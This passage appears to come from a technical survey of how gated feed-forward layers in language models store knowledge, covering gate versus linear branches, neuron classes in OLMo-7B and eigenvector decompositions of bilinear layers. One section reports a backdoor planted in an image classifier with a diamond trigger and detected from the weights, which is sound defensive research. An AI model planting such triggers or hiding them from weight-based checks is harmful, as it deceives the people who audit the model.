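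Some of the difference remains after correcting for guessing. The margin above chance fell by about 75% on ARC-Easy, about 35% on HellaSwag and about 11% on PIQA. The result supports the idea that these layers store knowledge, but it is not evidence about which vector is the key, because the factor scales the whole output.

### Swapping the branches

A more direct test would combine the gate from one input with the linear projection from another. One could run a model on "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Germany is" and record every neuron's gate output and linear projection at the country's name. One could then run the Spanish prompt twice more, first with its own gate outputs and the German linear projections, then with the German gate outputs and its own linear projections.

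Suppose one neuron promotes "Madrid" and another promotes "Berlin". The table lists the numbers for both neurons, with the "Madrid" neuron first, under three assumptions about where the prompts differ.

| Prompts differ in | Spanish gate outputs | Spanish linear projections | German gate outputs | German linear projections | Spanish gates with German linear projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
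| Linear projection | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 3: Berlin |
| Gate | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 0: Madrid |
| Both | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0: neither |

The answer "Berlin" would favour the linear projection as the key, and "Madrid" would favour the gate. But someone who takes the gate for the key could still explain "Berlin" by saying that the linear projection changed the value rather than the selection. So it would also help to record which neurons contribute most to the hybrid output, and whether they were active on the Spanish prompt or the German one.

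No published work appears to have run this swap in both directions on an ordinary gated model. *STEM* includes half of it. Replacing the stored numbers for "Spain" with those for "Germany" in every modified layer changed the prediction on a prompt about Spain from Madrid to Berlin. But these numbers are specific to each token by design, so it is unsurprising that they carry the country's identity, and *STEM* reports no matching swap of the gates. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the branches unequally. It follows an attention head's contribution through a feed-forward layer by freezing the gate outputs and passing the contribution through the linear projection, and does not try the reverse.

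The closest experiment is in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one true and one false. Vicidomini looks for a direction in the residual stream at the final full stop that separates true sentences from false ones. The preprint measures this separation by AUC, the probability that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The separation peaks at some layer and then declines, partly because of the feed-forward layers.

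To find out which branch is responsible, Vicidomini froze one branch at a time in the three layers after the peak, replacing its value for each sentence with the average over the pair. If s is a neuron's gate output, t is its linear projection and a bar marks the average, the difference between the two activations is

s₁t₁ − s₂t₂ = s̄(t₁ − t₂) + t̄(s₁ − s₂)

Within one layer, freezing the linear projection removes the first term and freezing the gate removes the second. The table gives the resulting increases in AUC over 250 pairs.

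| Model | AUC before freezing | Increase with gate frozen | Increase with linear projection frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.712 | 0.040 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.793 | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.551 | 0.028 | 0.123 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.740 | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.555 | 0.045 | 0.114 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.765 | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.574 | 0.113 | 0.103 |

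In every model except TinyLlama, six of the seven, freezing the linear projection had at least twice the effect of freezing the gate. Vicidomini puts the sampling error of a single AUC at about 0.022, so some of the smaller increases are uncertain, but the direction is fairly consistent. The linear projection seems to carry most of the difference between a true sentence and its false counterpart.

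Vicidomini concludes that the gate controls how much passes and the linear projection determines what passes, and calls the latter the "value stream". The result is also consistent with the view of Jaiswal and colleagues, who call that branch the key, because either a key or a value could vary with the content of the sentence. The method is also sensitive to where the gate is frozen, since freezing it before its nonlinearity instead of after reversed the sign of the result. The two sentences in each pair share their subject and final token, so they may activate nearly the same gates. If gates choose between Spain and Germany, an experiment on such pairs could easily miss it.

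## The view that both projections form one joint test

If the swap between Spain and Germany produced neither capital, that would suggest that the key is a conjunction of the two vectors rather than either one alone. On this view, the neuron compares the input with g and with u, and adds its value when both comparisons are positive. Gerstner and Schütze describe the geometry behind this view in their 2025 study of 12 gated models, which is based mainly on the weights.

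### Half of the plane or a quarter

A plain ReLU neuron has a positive activation on one side of a boundary, which is half of all input directions. A ReGLU neuron whose gate and linear vectors are identical covers the same half. If the two vectors are orthogonal, as in the toy neuron, the activation is positive only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. For other angles, let ρ be the cosine between g and u. The share of directions in which both projections are positive is then

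1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This is one half when ρ is 1, one third when ρ is 0.5, and a quarter when ρ is 0.

With Swish in the gate, the activation is also slightly positive when both projections are negative, so only strong positive activations are limited to the quarter where both are positive. The table compares three Swish neurons on inputs of length 3. The first is a plain neuron whose key points along (1, 1). The second is a gated neuron whose gate and linear vectors both point in that direction. The third is the toy neuron, with gate vector (1, 0) and linear vector (0, 1).

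| Input x | Angle from (1, 1) | Plain neuron | Gated, identical vectors | Toy neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.12, 2.12) | 0° | 2.86 | 8.57 | 4.02 |
| (3, 0) | 45° | 1.89 | 4.02 | 0 |
| (2.12, −2.12) | 90° | 0 | 0 | −4.02 |
| (−2.12, −2.12) | 180° | −0.14 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

All three neurons respond to (1, 1), but their responses fall off at different rates as the input rotates away from it. At 45°, the plain neuron keeps 66% of its activation, the gated neuron with identical vectors keeps 47%, and the toy neuron keeps none.

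A plain neuron could use a threshold to exclude (3, 0), but this works only while the unwanted input is weak. Any key that responds to (1, 1) must have at least one positive entry, so an input far enough along that axis will exceed the neuron's threshold. The toy neuron, by contrast, gives zero on (L, 0) for every L. Normalisation limits the input's total length but not how that length is divided among its features, so the difference could matter in a real model.

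The quarter is a share of directions, though, and inputs are not spread evenly across directions. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) studies Phi-2, a model with plain feed-forward layers. Among 400 sampled hidden units, the median unit was positive at 7.6% of positions, compared with 48% in the same architecture with random weights. The paper relates the units' thresholds to a component of the residual stream that stays constant across texts and can act like a bias. One vector per neuron is therefore enough for a rare response. A second vector allows the neuron to respond in a region with a corner, which a single threshold cannot produce.

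There is also a more exact sense in which the two vectors act together. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, define what a hidden unit reads as the gradient of its activation, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the activation fastest. In a plain neuron the gradient always lies along k. In a gated neuron, the product rule gives

f′(g·x)(u·x) g + f(g·x) u

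Each vector's weight in this sum depends on the other vector's projection. For the toy neuron, the gradient is about (3.27, 1.76) at the input (2, 3) and (0.55, 1.76) at (2, 0.5). The gate projection is 2 at both inputs, but the gate vector has a much smaller weight at the second because the linear projection is only 0.5. At (2, −3) the first entry is −3.27, so increasing the gate projection lowers the activation.

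### Double checking

A conjunction might combine two different conditions, such as French text and a plural subject. But Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons in which both vectors seem to test for the same thing, which they call double checking. Even orthogonal vectors can do this, because both can be similar to a third vector. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) stands for a concept, the toy neuron tests for that concept twice.

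They looked for examples in OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. For each neuron, they listed the tokens whose vectors in the model's final matrix best match the neuron's gate, linear and output vectors, then searched 20 million tokens of text for its strongest activations. A neuron's name gives its layer, counted from zero, and its number within the layer.

Neuron 28.9766 promotes the word "well". Its linear vector resembles its output vector, and "well" is also among the top tokens for its gate vector, with "far" and "high" among the bottom tokens. The neuron's activation is large and positive when both projections indicate that the residual stream already favors "well". The strongest example is an activation of 18.63 on the word "Oh" in a text that continues with ", well".

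Neuron 29.10900, which promotes "these", tests for the absence of "these" in the residual stream. Its linear vector is roughly the reverse of its output vector, so the linear projection is positive when the residual stream points away from "these". The gate vector has "today" and "nowadays" at its positive end and "these" at its negative end. The neuron therefore promotes "these" when the model seems to be predicting an expression of present time but not yet "these". Gerstner and Schütze attribute this to the phrase "these days". The strongest example comes from a sentence about how quickly social media tools come and go, where "these days" would fit, although the actual next token is a full stop.

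The gate and linear vectors within each of these two neurons are far from orthogonal, with cosines of 0.48 and 0.50. Neuron 29.4180 is closer to the ideal of orthogonality, with a cosine of −0.03, yet "here" is a top token for both of its vectors. The neuron promotes "there", and its strongest activation is on "here or".

These examples are individually persuasive, but they come from a small and unusual group. Gerstner and Schütze chose from neurons whose output vectors strongly promote or suppress a few tokens. By their count, 1,729 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons, about 0.5%, fit this description. They generally picked the clearest case in each class, and all of the chosen neurons are in the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that readers could accuse them of cherry-picking and that neurons in earlier layers may behave differently.

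Their less selective examples are harder to interpret. The gate vector of neuron 30.3143 matches words for sources of authority, such as "officials" and "researchers", and its linear vector, with the sign reversed, matches words for uncertainty, such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". This looks like a conjunction of two conditions, perhaps for news reports that quote the police. But they found the neuron because it responds to the word "Philippines", and they could not explain the connection. So even when both vectors are readable, their conjunction may not describe when the neuron is active.

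### Six classes of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze classify all neurons, not only the readable ones, by comparing the directions each neuron reads with the direction it writes. They compute the cosines between its gate, linear and output vectors and use 0.5 as the threshold for similarity. They keep the sign of the linear–output cosine but use only the size of the gate–output cosine, because reversing both u and v flips its sign without changing what the neuron does. The table gives the resulting counts for OLMo-7B, including neurons that Gerstner and Schütze list as atypical members of a class.

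| Class | Linear–output cosine | Size of gate–output cosine | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 23,942 | 6.8% |
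| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 192,377 | 54.6% |

The remaining cosine, between the gate and linear vectors, shows whether the neuron reads one direction or two. In the ideal enrichment or depletion neuron, all three vectors lie on one line. In the ideal conditional neuron, the linear and output vectors lie on one line and the gate vector is perpendicular to it.

In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, meaning they belong to one of the first five classes. In layers 7 to 11, the share reaches 50%. More than 80% of these neurons are in the conditional enrichment class. The other models also have many conditional enrichment neurons in their early-middle layers, and in all of them the balance shifts towards depletion near the end.

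The threshold of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, as Gerstner and Schütze say. Neuron 29.10900 counts as conditional depletion because its gate–output cosine is −0.4992, and a change in the third decimal place would make it a depletion neuron. The classes also don't form separate clusters. Many neurons with an "orthogonal" output have a moderately positive or negative linear–output cosine, and almost none match the ideal forms exactly.

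Conditional enrichment, the largest class after orthogonal output, fits the conjunction less well than its name suggests, because the conjunction describes only the half of the behaviour in which the linear projection is positive. If the toy neuron has the output vector (0, 1), it writes in the same direction that its linear vector reads. It then raises the second coordinate from 3 to 8.28 on the input (2, 3), as a joint test would, but lowers it from −3 to −8.28 on (2, −3). An open gate therefore enlarges the second coordinate whatever its sign. This is a condition followed by a linear map, much like the view that the gate is the key, except that the retrieved map is now identified as amplification.

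### Would random vectors look the same?

The gate–linear cosine is mostly close to zero across the 12 models. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that most neurons operate on two directions of the residual stream, which makes them more expressive, and they connect this with double checking. The first conclusion follows directly, but the link to double checking needs more support, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. In the 4,096 dimensions of OLMo-7B, the cosine between two random vectors typically has a size of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A gate–linear cosine near zero could therefore be left over from the random initial weights.

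The existence of a direction similar to both g and u doesn't support double checking either, since the sum of any two orthogonal vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Double checking requires that this shared direction represent something in the model, and the cosine between g and u doesn't measure that.

In OLMo-7B, a cosine of 0.5 is 32 times the typical size for two random vectors. Over a third of the model's neurons have a linear–output cosine above 0.5, which chance cannot explain, so training must have aligned those vectors. Training must also have aligned the gate and linear vectors of the "well" neuron, 28.9766, whose cosine of 0.48 is about 30 times the random size. This neuron is good evidence that the two vectors can test for one concept, but partly because they are aligned and so are not independent checks.

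Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional neurons may be more common than unconditional ones because double checking is more precise. In OLMo-7B, conditional enrichment neurons outnumber enrichment neurons by about 470 to 1. A simpler explanation is that training aligns the linear vector with the output vector and leaves the gate vector roughly orthogonal to both, as it was at the start. Conditional enrichment would then be common whether or not it made detection more precise.

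One way to separate these explanations is to pair each neuron's gate vector with the linear vector of another neuron in the same layer. If double checking is common, the real pairs should share top tokens far more often than the shuffled ones. Oh and colleagues used this kind of shuffling to study input and output vectors. They re-paired the vectors without changing them and compared the trained pairing with 999 shuffled ones. Their statistic depends on the pairing and measures the symmetry of the layer's effect on small changes in the input. In their GELU models, every trained network scored above all of its shuffled versions, while networks with random weights fell within the shuffled range.

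This supports the idea behind the six classes, that the relation between what a neuron reads and what it writes is learned, but it does not test the relation between a gated neuron's two reading vectors. Oh and colleagues also describe a 2026 follow-up by Gerstner and colleagues that compares the input and output vectors of gated neurons with mismatched pairs, a baseline that the 2025 study lacked for its classes.

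### How closely a product resembles AND

A logical AND is on only when both of its inputs are on. A gated neuron's activation differs from this in several ways, and how much it differs depends on the gate function.

A bilinear neuron gives 6 when its projections are (2, 3) and also when they are (−2, −3), so it detects whether the two agree in sign, which is a different logical operation. For (−2, −3), ReGLU gives zero and SwiGLU usually gives little, but a small activation may still be useful. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong et al. (2026) studied models with smooth activation functions and intervened on the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a small group of neurons. The intervention harmed grammatical ability in particular, while a control with the same effect on perplexity did more damage on non-grammatical benchmarks. Gerstner and Schütze themselves found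 a neuron in OLMo-7B, 31.9634, that is easiest to interpret when both of its projections are negative.

A product also lets a strong match with one vector make up for a weak match with the other. The toy neuron has an activation of 5.28 on (2, 3) and 5.29 on (0.5, 17), although the second input matches the gate vector only weakly. This matters less if the input's component in the plane of the two vectors has a fixed length, because the product is then largest when the projections are about equal. Normalisation fixes only the length of the whole input, so the length of that component can still vary.

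The toy neuron differs most importantly from an AND when the gate is open and the linear projection is negative. An AND would give zero there, but the neuron gives −4.02 on (2.12, −2.12), equal in magnitude to its response to the concept. Whether this undermines the conjunction in practice depends on how often a trained neuron receives such inputs. The extreme activations in Gerstner and Schütze's case studies give some indication of this.

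| Neuron | Token | Gate–linear cosine | Largest positive activation | Largest negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | review | 0.53 | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| 28.9766 | well | 0.48 | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| 29.10900 | these | 0.50 | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| 29.4180 | there | −0.03 | 14.41 | −2.31 |
| 30.10972 | when | −0.45 | 2.67 | −6.14 |

For the first four neurons, the largest positive activation is five to six times the size of the largest negative one. These positive values almost certainly come from inputs on which both projections are positive, because with a negative gate projection, even an activation of 12.79 would require a linear projection below −45. A joint test should produce this pattern. It is most striking in neuron 29.4180, whose vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the weights alone give no reason to expect the two projections to have the same sign. The model's input text must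 tend to make both positive at once.

Neuron 30.10972 promotes "when" through negative activations. This is consistent with the conjunction, because reversing the neuron's linear and output vectors together would make those activations positive without changing the neuron's output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction in gated models have negative activations, which the same symmetry could explain. If every neuron were a one-sided detector and training set the sign at random, about half would have negative activations. The conjunction faces a problem only if the same neuron is useful with both positive and negative activations.

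Neuron 25.8607 may be such a case. All three of its vectors match words related to cities, and it responds to "Paris". If the gate opens but the linear projection does not indicate that the text is about a city, the neuron promotes related meanings that are not cities, such as the French government. On this interpretation, the second test determines which of two readings of a word the neuron promotes, whereas an AND would output nothing if that test failed.

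Gerstner and Schütze offer their interpretations as possible explanations. They ran no ablations for their 2025 study, so it doesn't measure how much a model relies on either behaviour. One could set a neuron's activation to zero whenever either projection has the wrong sign for its supposed conjunction, and measure the increase in loss. If the loss hardly changed, the joint test would adequately describe that neuron. A large increase would mean that the removed activations are part of what the neuron does.

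## The view that the layer is a quadratic form

The joint test and the two views before it are ways to look for a key in each neuron. Some researchers instead choose a direction in the output, such as the one that raises the score of a particular token, and work out how the whole layer contributes to it. In a bilinear layer, that contribution is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of input coordinates. Standard linear algebra can break this form into parts exactly.

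### Why drop the neuron?

The proposal comes from Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. It starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, such as "this text is in French". If the hypothesis is right, most neurons respond to a mixture of features, so examining neurons one by one won't explain the layer.

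In a ReLU layer it is hard to use any unit other than the neuron, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Sharkey describes ReLU as multiplying the neuron's dot product by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise. This multiplier depends on all the features in the input, since any of them can push the dot product below zero. In general, the only way to find it is to run the layer.

In a bilinear layer, the multiplier is simply the other projection. Suppose the input consists of two features, x = a·p + b·q, where p and q are their directions and a and b are their strengths. A neuron's activation is then

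(g·x)(u·x) = a²(g·p)(u·p) + ab[(g·p)(u·q) + (g·q)(u·p)] + b²(g·q)(u·q)

Adding features adds terms, but each term involves at most two features. One can therefore study each pair separately and add up the results, using whichever directions are easiest to interpret.

Sharkey ran no experiments. The note mainly extends the mathematical framework of Elhage and colleagues, which had covered only transformers without feed-forward layers. In a one-layer transformer, each projection acts on the sum of the token's embedding and the output of attention. Multiplying the projections gives terms that pair the embedding with itself, the embedding with attention, and attention with itself. Sharkey also suggested adding 1 to one of the projections and keeping the rest of it small, so that this projection would only slightly modify the other. The gpt-oss models later used the same offset in a SwiGLU layer,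 without requiring the rest of the projection to be small.

### From weights to eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, turned the proposal into a method. They developed it further with Oramas and Sharkey in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. Let w be the chosen output direction. The layer's output along w is

w·FF(x) = (w·v₁)(g₁·x)(u₁·x) + … + (w·vₘ)(gₘ·x)(uₘ·x)

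Each product (g·x)(u·x) can be written as xᵀ(guᵀ)x, where guᵀ is the outer product of g and u. The sum is therefore

w·FF(x) = xᵀQx, with Q = (w·v₁)g₁u₁ᵀ + … + (w·vₘ)gₘuₘᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of Q is the weight on the product of input coordinates i and j. Stacking the matrices for all the output coordinates gives a third-order tensor, which is a three-dimensional array of numbers:

B[k, i, j] = sum over neurons of v[k] · g[i] · u[j]

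The tensor fully specifies the layer, and Q is a weighted sum of its slices, with the entries of w as weights.

The next step is to make Q symmetric. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, the output depends only on the sum of the entries in positions (i, j) and (j, i), so one can replace both entries with their average. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ and perpendicular eigenvectors e, which are taken here to have length 1. In terms of these,

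w·FF(x) = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

In the eigenvector basis, the quadratic form has no products between different directions, so each eigenvector contributes separately. The absolute value of its eigenvalue limits how much it can contribute, so a researcher can try keeping only the few terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues.

For the toy neuron, with gate vector (1, 0), linear vector (0, 1) and no Swish, suppose w·v is 1. Q then has a single non-zero entry, a 1 in the first row and second column. Averaging puts 1/2 in both off-diagonal positions. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues +1/2 and −1/2, and the product becomes a difference of two squares:

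x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

For (2, 3) this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6, and for (2, −3) it gives 0.25 − 6.25 = −6. The positive eigenvector is the concept direction from double checking, and the negative eigenvector is the direction along which the two tests give results of opposite sign.

The same calculation works for any neuron. If the gate and linear vectors have length 1 and cosine ρ, the eigenvalues are (ρ + 1)/2 and (ρ − 1)/2. For a cosine of 0.48, as in the "well" neuron of OLMo-7B, they would be 0.74 and −0.26 without the Swish. Aligning the two vectors therefore strengthens the shared test and weakens the subtraction.

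On this view, the eigenvector is the closest thing to a key. Each term compares the input with a single vector, as a plain neuron does, and the eigenvalue determines how much of the output w the term produces. But the response is squared, so without biases the whole layer, like a single bilinear neuron, gives the same output for an input and its negative, whatever the weights.

This would be a serious limitation if the model represented opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", as opposite directions and nothing else. The layer can get around it by multiplying the relevant direction by some component of the residual stream that always has the same sign. Biases do the same job. Adding b to the gate projection and c to the linear projection gives

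(g·x + b)(u·x + c) = (g·x)(u·x) + c(g·x) + b(u·x) + bc

and the two middle terms change sign with the input. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* mostly uses models without biases, because leaving them out did not harm performance. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation* (2025) proposes a signed quadratic function instead.

### Handwritten digits

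Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Their model had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output, with a width of 300. For each digit, they set w to the direction used to score that digit and used the embedding to turn the eigenvectors into images.

Many of the leading positive eigenvectors looked like whole digits, including 0, 2, 3 and 6, while others looked like parts of digits. Keeping only 10 eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. When Pearce and colleagues retrained the model from different random weights, the top five or so eigenvectors for each digit had close matches in the new model, with cosines of around 0.9.

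The images were this clean partly because the models were trained with regularisation. Without it, the eigenvectors were noisy and had large values near the edges of the image, where few digits have any ink. Adding random noise between the layers removed the edge values and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the images smoother but lowered accuracy. A model trained with both was as accurate as one trained with neither, so different sets of weights can evidently do the task equally well without being equally readable.

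Squaring also makes one eigenvector respond to unrelated patterns. One eigenvector for the digit 1 has a stroke with one slant in its positive region and a stroke with another slant in its negative region. An image that matches only one region gives a large response, but an image that matches both gives a small one because the two dot products cancel before squaring.

A puzzle with a known answer provides a stricter test. Stephen Casper challenged researchers to work out how an MNIST classifier labelled its images. The hidden rule was to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the same picture with black and white swapped. Others had solved the puzzle using the dataset and a hint. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* reports that a bilinear model trained on the same task had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed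 the target picture.

This is impressive because it required only the weights, but the task suits the method unusually well. A square gives the same output for a pattern and its negative, which is nearly the hidden rule. The method doesn't work on the original classifier, so the researchers had to train a new one.

### From "swim" to negation

Language is harder because it is less obvious which output directions to choose. Pearce and colleagues began with a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They took the direction that scores the token "swim" and subtracted the average direction for nine other verbs. They did this because, without the subtraction, the eigenvectors mostly captured grammar that would suit any verb.

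One positive eigenvector responded when the subject of the sentence was an aquatic animal. A negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The largest positive eigenvector responded to the words "love to" and to putting on clothes. It apparently responded to clothes because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit".

In a deeper model, the output of a middle layer affects later layers as well as the final scores, so token directions are no longer enough. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* takes its output directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a separately trained network that represents a model's activations using a few active features out of many.

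The main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories. One output feature promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe" after negations such as "not" and "never". The strongest interactions in its matrix Q pair an input feature for negation with an input feature that promotes negative words. Neither kind of feature interacts much with itself, so the output feature needs both.

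Q has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. When an input feature for sentiment occurs alone, it activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When it occurs with a negation, the positive eigenvector's contribution is larger. The toy neuron behaves the same way. The input (3, 0) gives 2.25 − 2.25 = 0, while (3, 3) gives 9 − 0 = 9. The two eigenvectors alone predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where that feature is active.

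Two eigenvalues of opposite sign always combine into a single product, because

λa² − μb² = (√λ·a + √μ·b)(√λ·a − √μ·b)

For the eigenvalues 0.62 and −0.66, the vectors that define the two factors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about −0.03. The top of the circuit is therefore equivalent to one bilinear neuron that tests for two separate things, whether or not the layer contains such a neuron. In this case, the quadratic form and the joint test give the same explanation, but the eigenvectors can reveal a conjunction even when the model has spread it over many neurons.

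The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit. Their broader survey covers SAE features in three bilinear language models with 33 million, 162 million and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector predicted a feature's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75. These figures count only inputs on which the feature was active, and the approximation is less accurate on other inputs.

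The results also depend heavily on the SAE. In the largest model, the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59 when the SAE was trained 16 times as long, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Once w is fixed, the eigenvectors come from the weights alone, but choosing a good w required a lot of data.

### Is there only one decomposition?

If eigenvectors are to replace neurons as keys, it matters whether a layer has one natural set of eigenvectors. The neurons in a bilinear layer are not unique, because one can swap a neuron's gate and linear vectors, or double one and halve the other, without changing what the layer computes.

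The function does not determine the number of neurons either. Each neuron is a rank-one term in the tensor B, an array whose entries are products of one entry from each of the neuron's three vectors. Different sets of rank-one terms can give the same function. The toy neuron computes x₁x₂ alone, but two neurons can also compute it. The first has both reading vectors equal to (0.5, 0.5) and output vector v, and the second has both equal to (0.5, −0.5) and output vector −v. Infinitely many pairs of neurons can compute x₁² + x₂², because the squares of the input's coordinates along any two perpendicular axes have the same sum.

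Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) show in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal, even if their neurons differ. They use this to measure the similarity of two models as a cosine between symmetrised tensors, weighted so that the cosine matches the average similarity of the models' outputs on random Gaussian inputs.

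They tested the measure on a backdoor. During training, they added a small black diamond to 10% of a set of house-number images and labelled those images as 9. The resulting model classified 96% of images with a diamond as 9 and still had 81% accuracy on clean test images. The table shows how clearly several measures separated versions of the model saved before the backdoor training from versions saved afterwards. The score is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups.

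| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Symmetrised tensor | 0.24 |
| Symmetrised tensor, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but it requires already knowing about the diamond. The change showed up in the tensor without any images, and without anyone deciding what the right unit is. However, the model had only one bilinear layer. The language model in the same work had attention layers but no feed-forward layers, so it provides no evidence about feed-forward layers in language models.

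For a given w, the eigenvectors are unique except for their sign, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal, but they change with w. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is the bilinear toy neuron with output vector (1, 0). The second has both reading vectors equal to (1, 0) and output vector (0, 1), so it writes x₁² to the second output coordinate.

| Output direction w | Quadratic form | Eigenvector and eigenvalue | Eigenvector and eigenvalue |
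|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x₁x₂ | (0.71, 0.71): 0.5 | (0.71, −0.71): −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | x₁² | (1, 0): 1 | (0, 1): 0 |
| (1, 1) | x₁x₂ + x₁² | (0.92, 0.38): 1.21 | (0.38, −0.92): −0.21 |

The eigenvectors differ from row to row even though the layer is the same. The layer therefore has no fixed list of keys, only a separate list for each output direction. A bilinear layer the size of those in OLMo-7B would have 11,008 neurons, but it would have 4,096 eigenvectors for each output direction, or nearly 17 million for a complete set of output directions.

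Eigenvectors for different outputs can also overlap. Adding an eigenvector for 3 to every image might make the MNIST model misclassify the images as 3s, but it could also excite the eigenvectors for other digits. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* instead constructs a mask that has a dot product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a selected set. It likens these masks to keys because they activate one eigenvector more specifically than the eigenvector itself would. A mask for 3 caused more errors than a shuffled version of the same mask, although it looked nothing like a 3. Even within this approach, "key" can mean either the vector that the layer compares with the input or the input that most specifically activates that vector.

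A singular value decomposition of the whole tensor finds the output directions with the strongest interactions, without requiring a choice of w. On MNIST, the first such direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a prominent horizontal line, especially 5. The less important directions were harder to describe.

Another worry is that the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, whereas the features in a model need not be. Suppose an output depends on (p·x)² + (q·x)², where p and q are vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60°. The eigenvectors point along p + q and p − q, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and neither matches p or q. The eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue is a blend of the two features. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) nevertheless treats the perpendicular eigenvectors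 as an advantage, because they offer a basis for separating the parts of a computation.

Later work has tried to relax the constraint by learning quadratic features from data. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), each learned feature is a product of two dot products, like a bilinear neuron. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies a related design to language-model activations and finds that it recovers a stable input subspace even though the individual features differ. Similarly, the sum x₁² + x₂² depends on a fixed plane but doesn't single out any pair of perpendicular axes within it. If this is common in language models, a small group of directions may be a better candidate for a key than any single direction.

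All of this work is recent and small in scale. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) discusses only three substantive works on interpretability, which it ranks among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

### The bilinear layer inside SwiGLU

Since the leading open models use SwiGLU or GEGLU, the method would be of limited interest if it had no connection to them. There is an exact one for layers without biases, which include those of the Llama family. Write z for a neuron's gate projection g·x and y for its linear projection u·x, so that its activation is

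a(x) = σ(z)·z·y

Replacing x with −x reverses the signs of both z and y. Their product stays the same, and only the sigmoid changes:

a(−x) = σ(−z)·z·y

The sigmoid satisfies σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 and σ(z) − σ(−z) = tanh(z/2). Adding and subtracting the two activations therefore gives

a(x) + a(−x) = z·y

a(x) − a(−x) = z·y·tanh(z/2)

The neuron's activations on an input and its negation add up to the activation of a bilinear neuron with the same weights. Their difference is that bilinear activation multiplied by the hyperbolic tangent of half the gate projection. Because the layer adds up its neurons, both identities hold for the whole layer. The toy neuron has an activation of 5.28 on (2, 3) and 0.72 on (−2, −3), which add up to 6. The difference is 4.57, or 6 × tanh(1) apart from rounding.

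Half the sum and half the difference give back the original activation:

a(x) = ½·z·y + ½·z·y·tanh(z/2)

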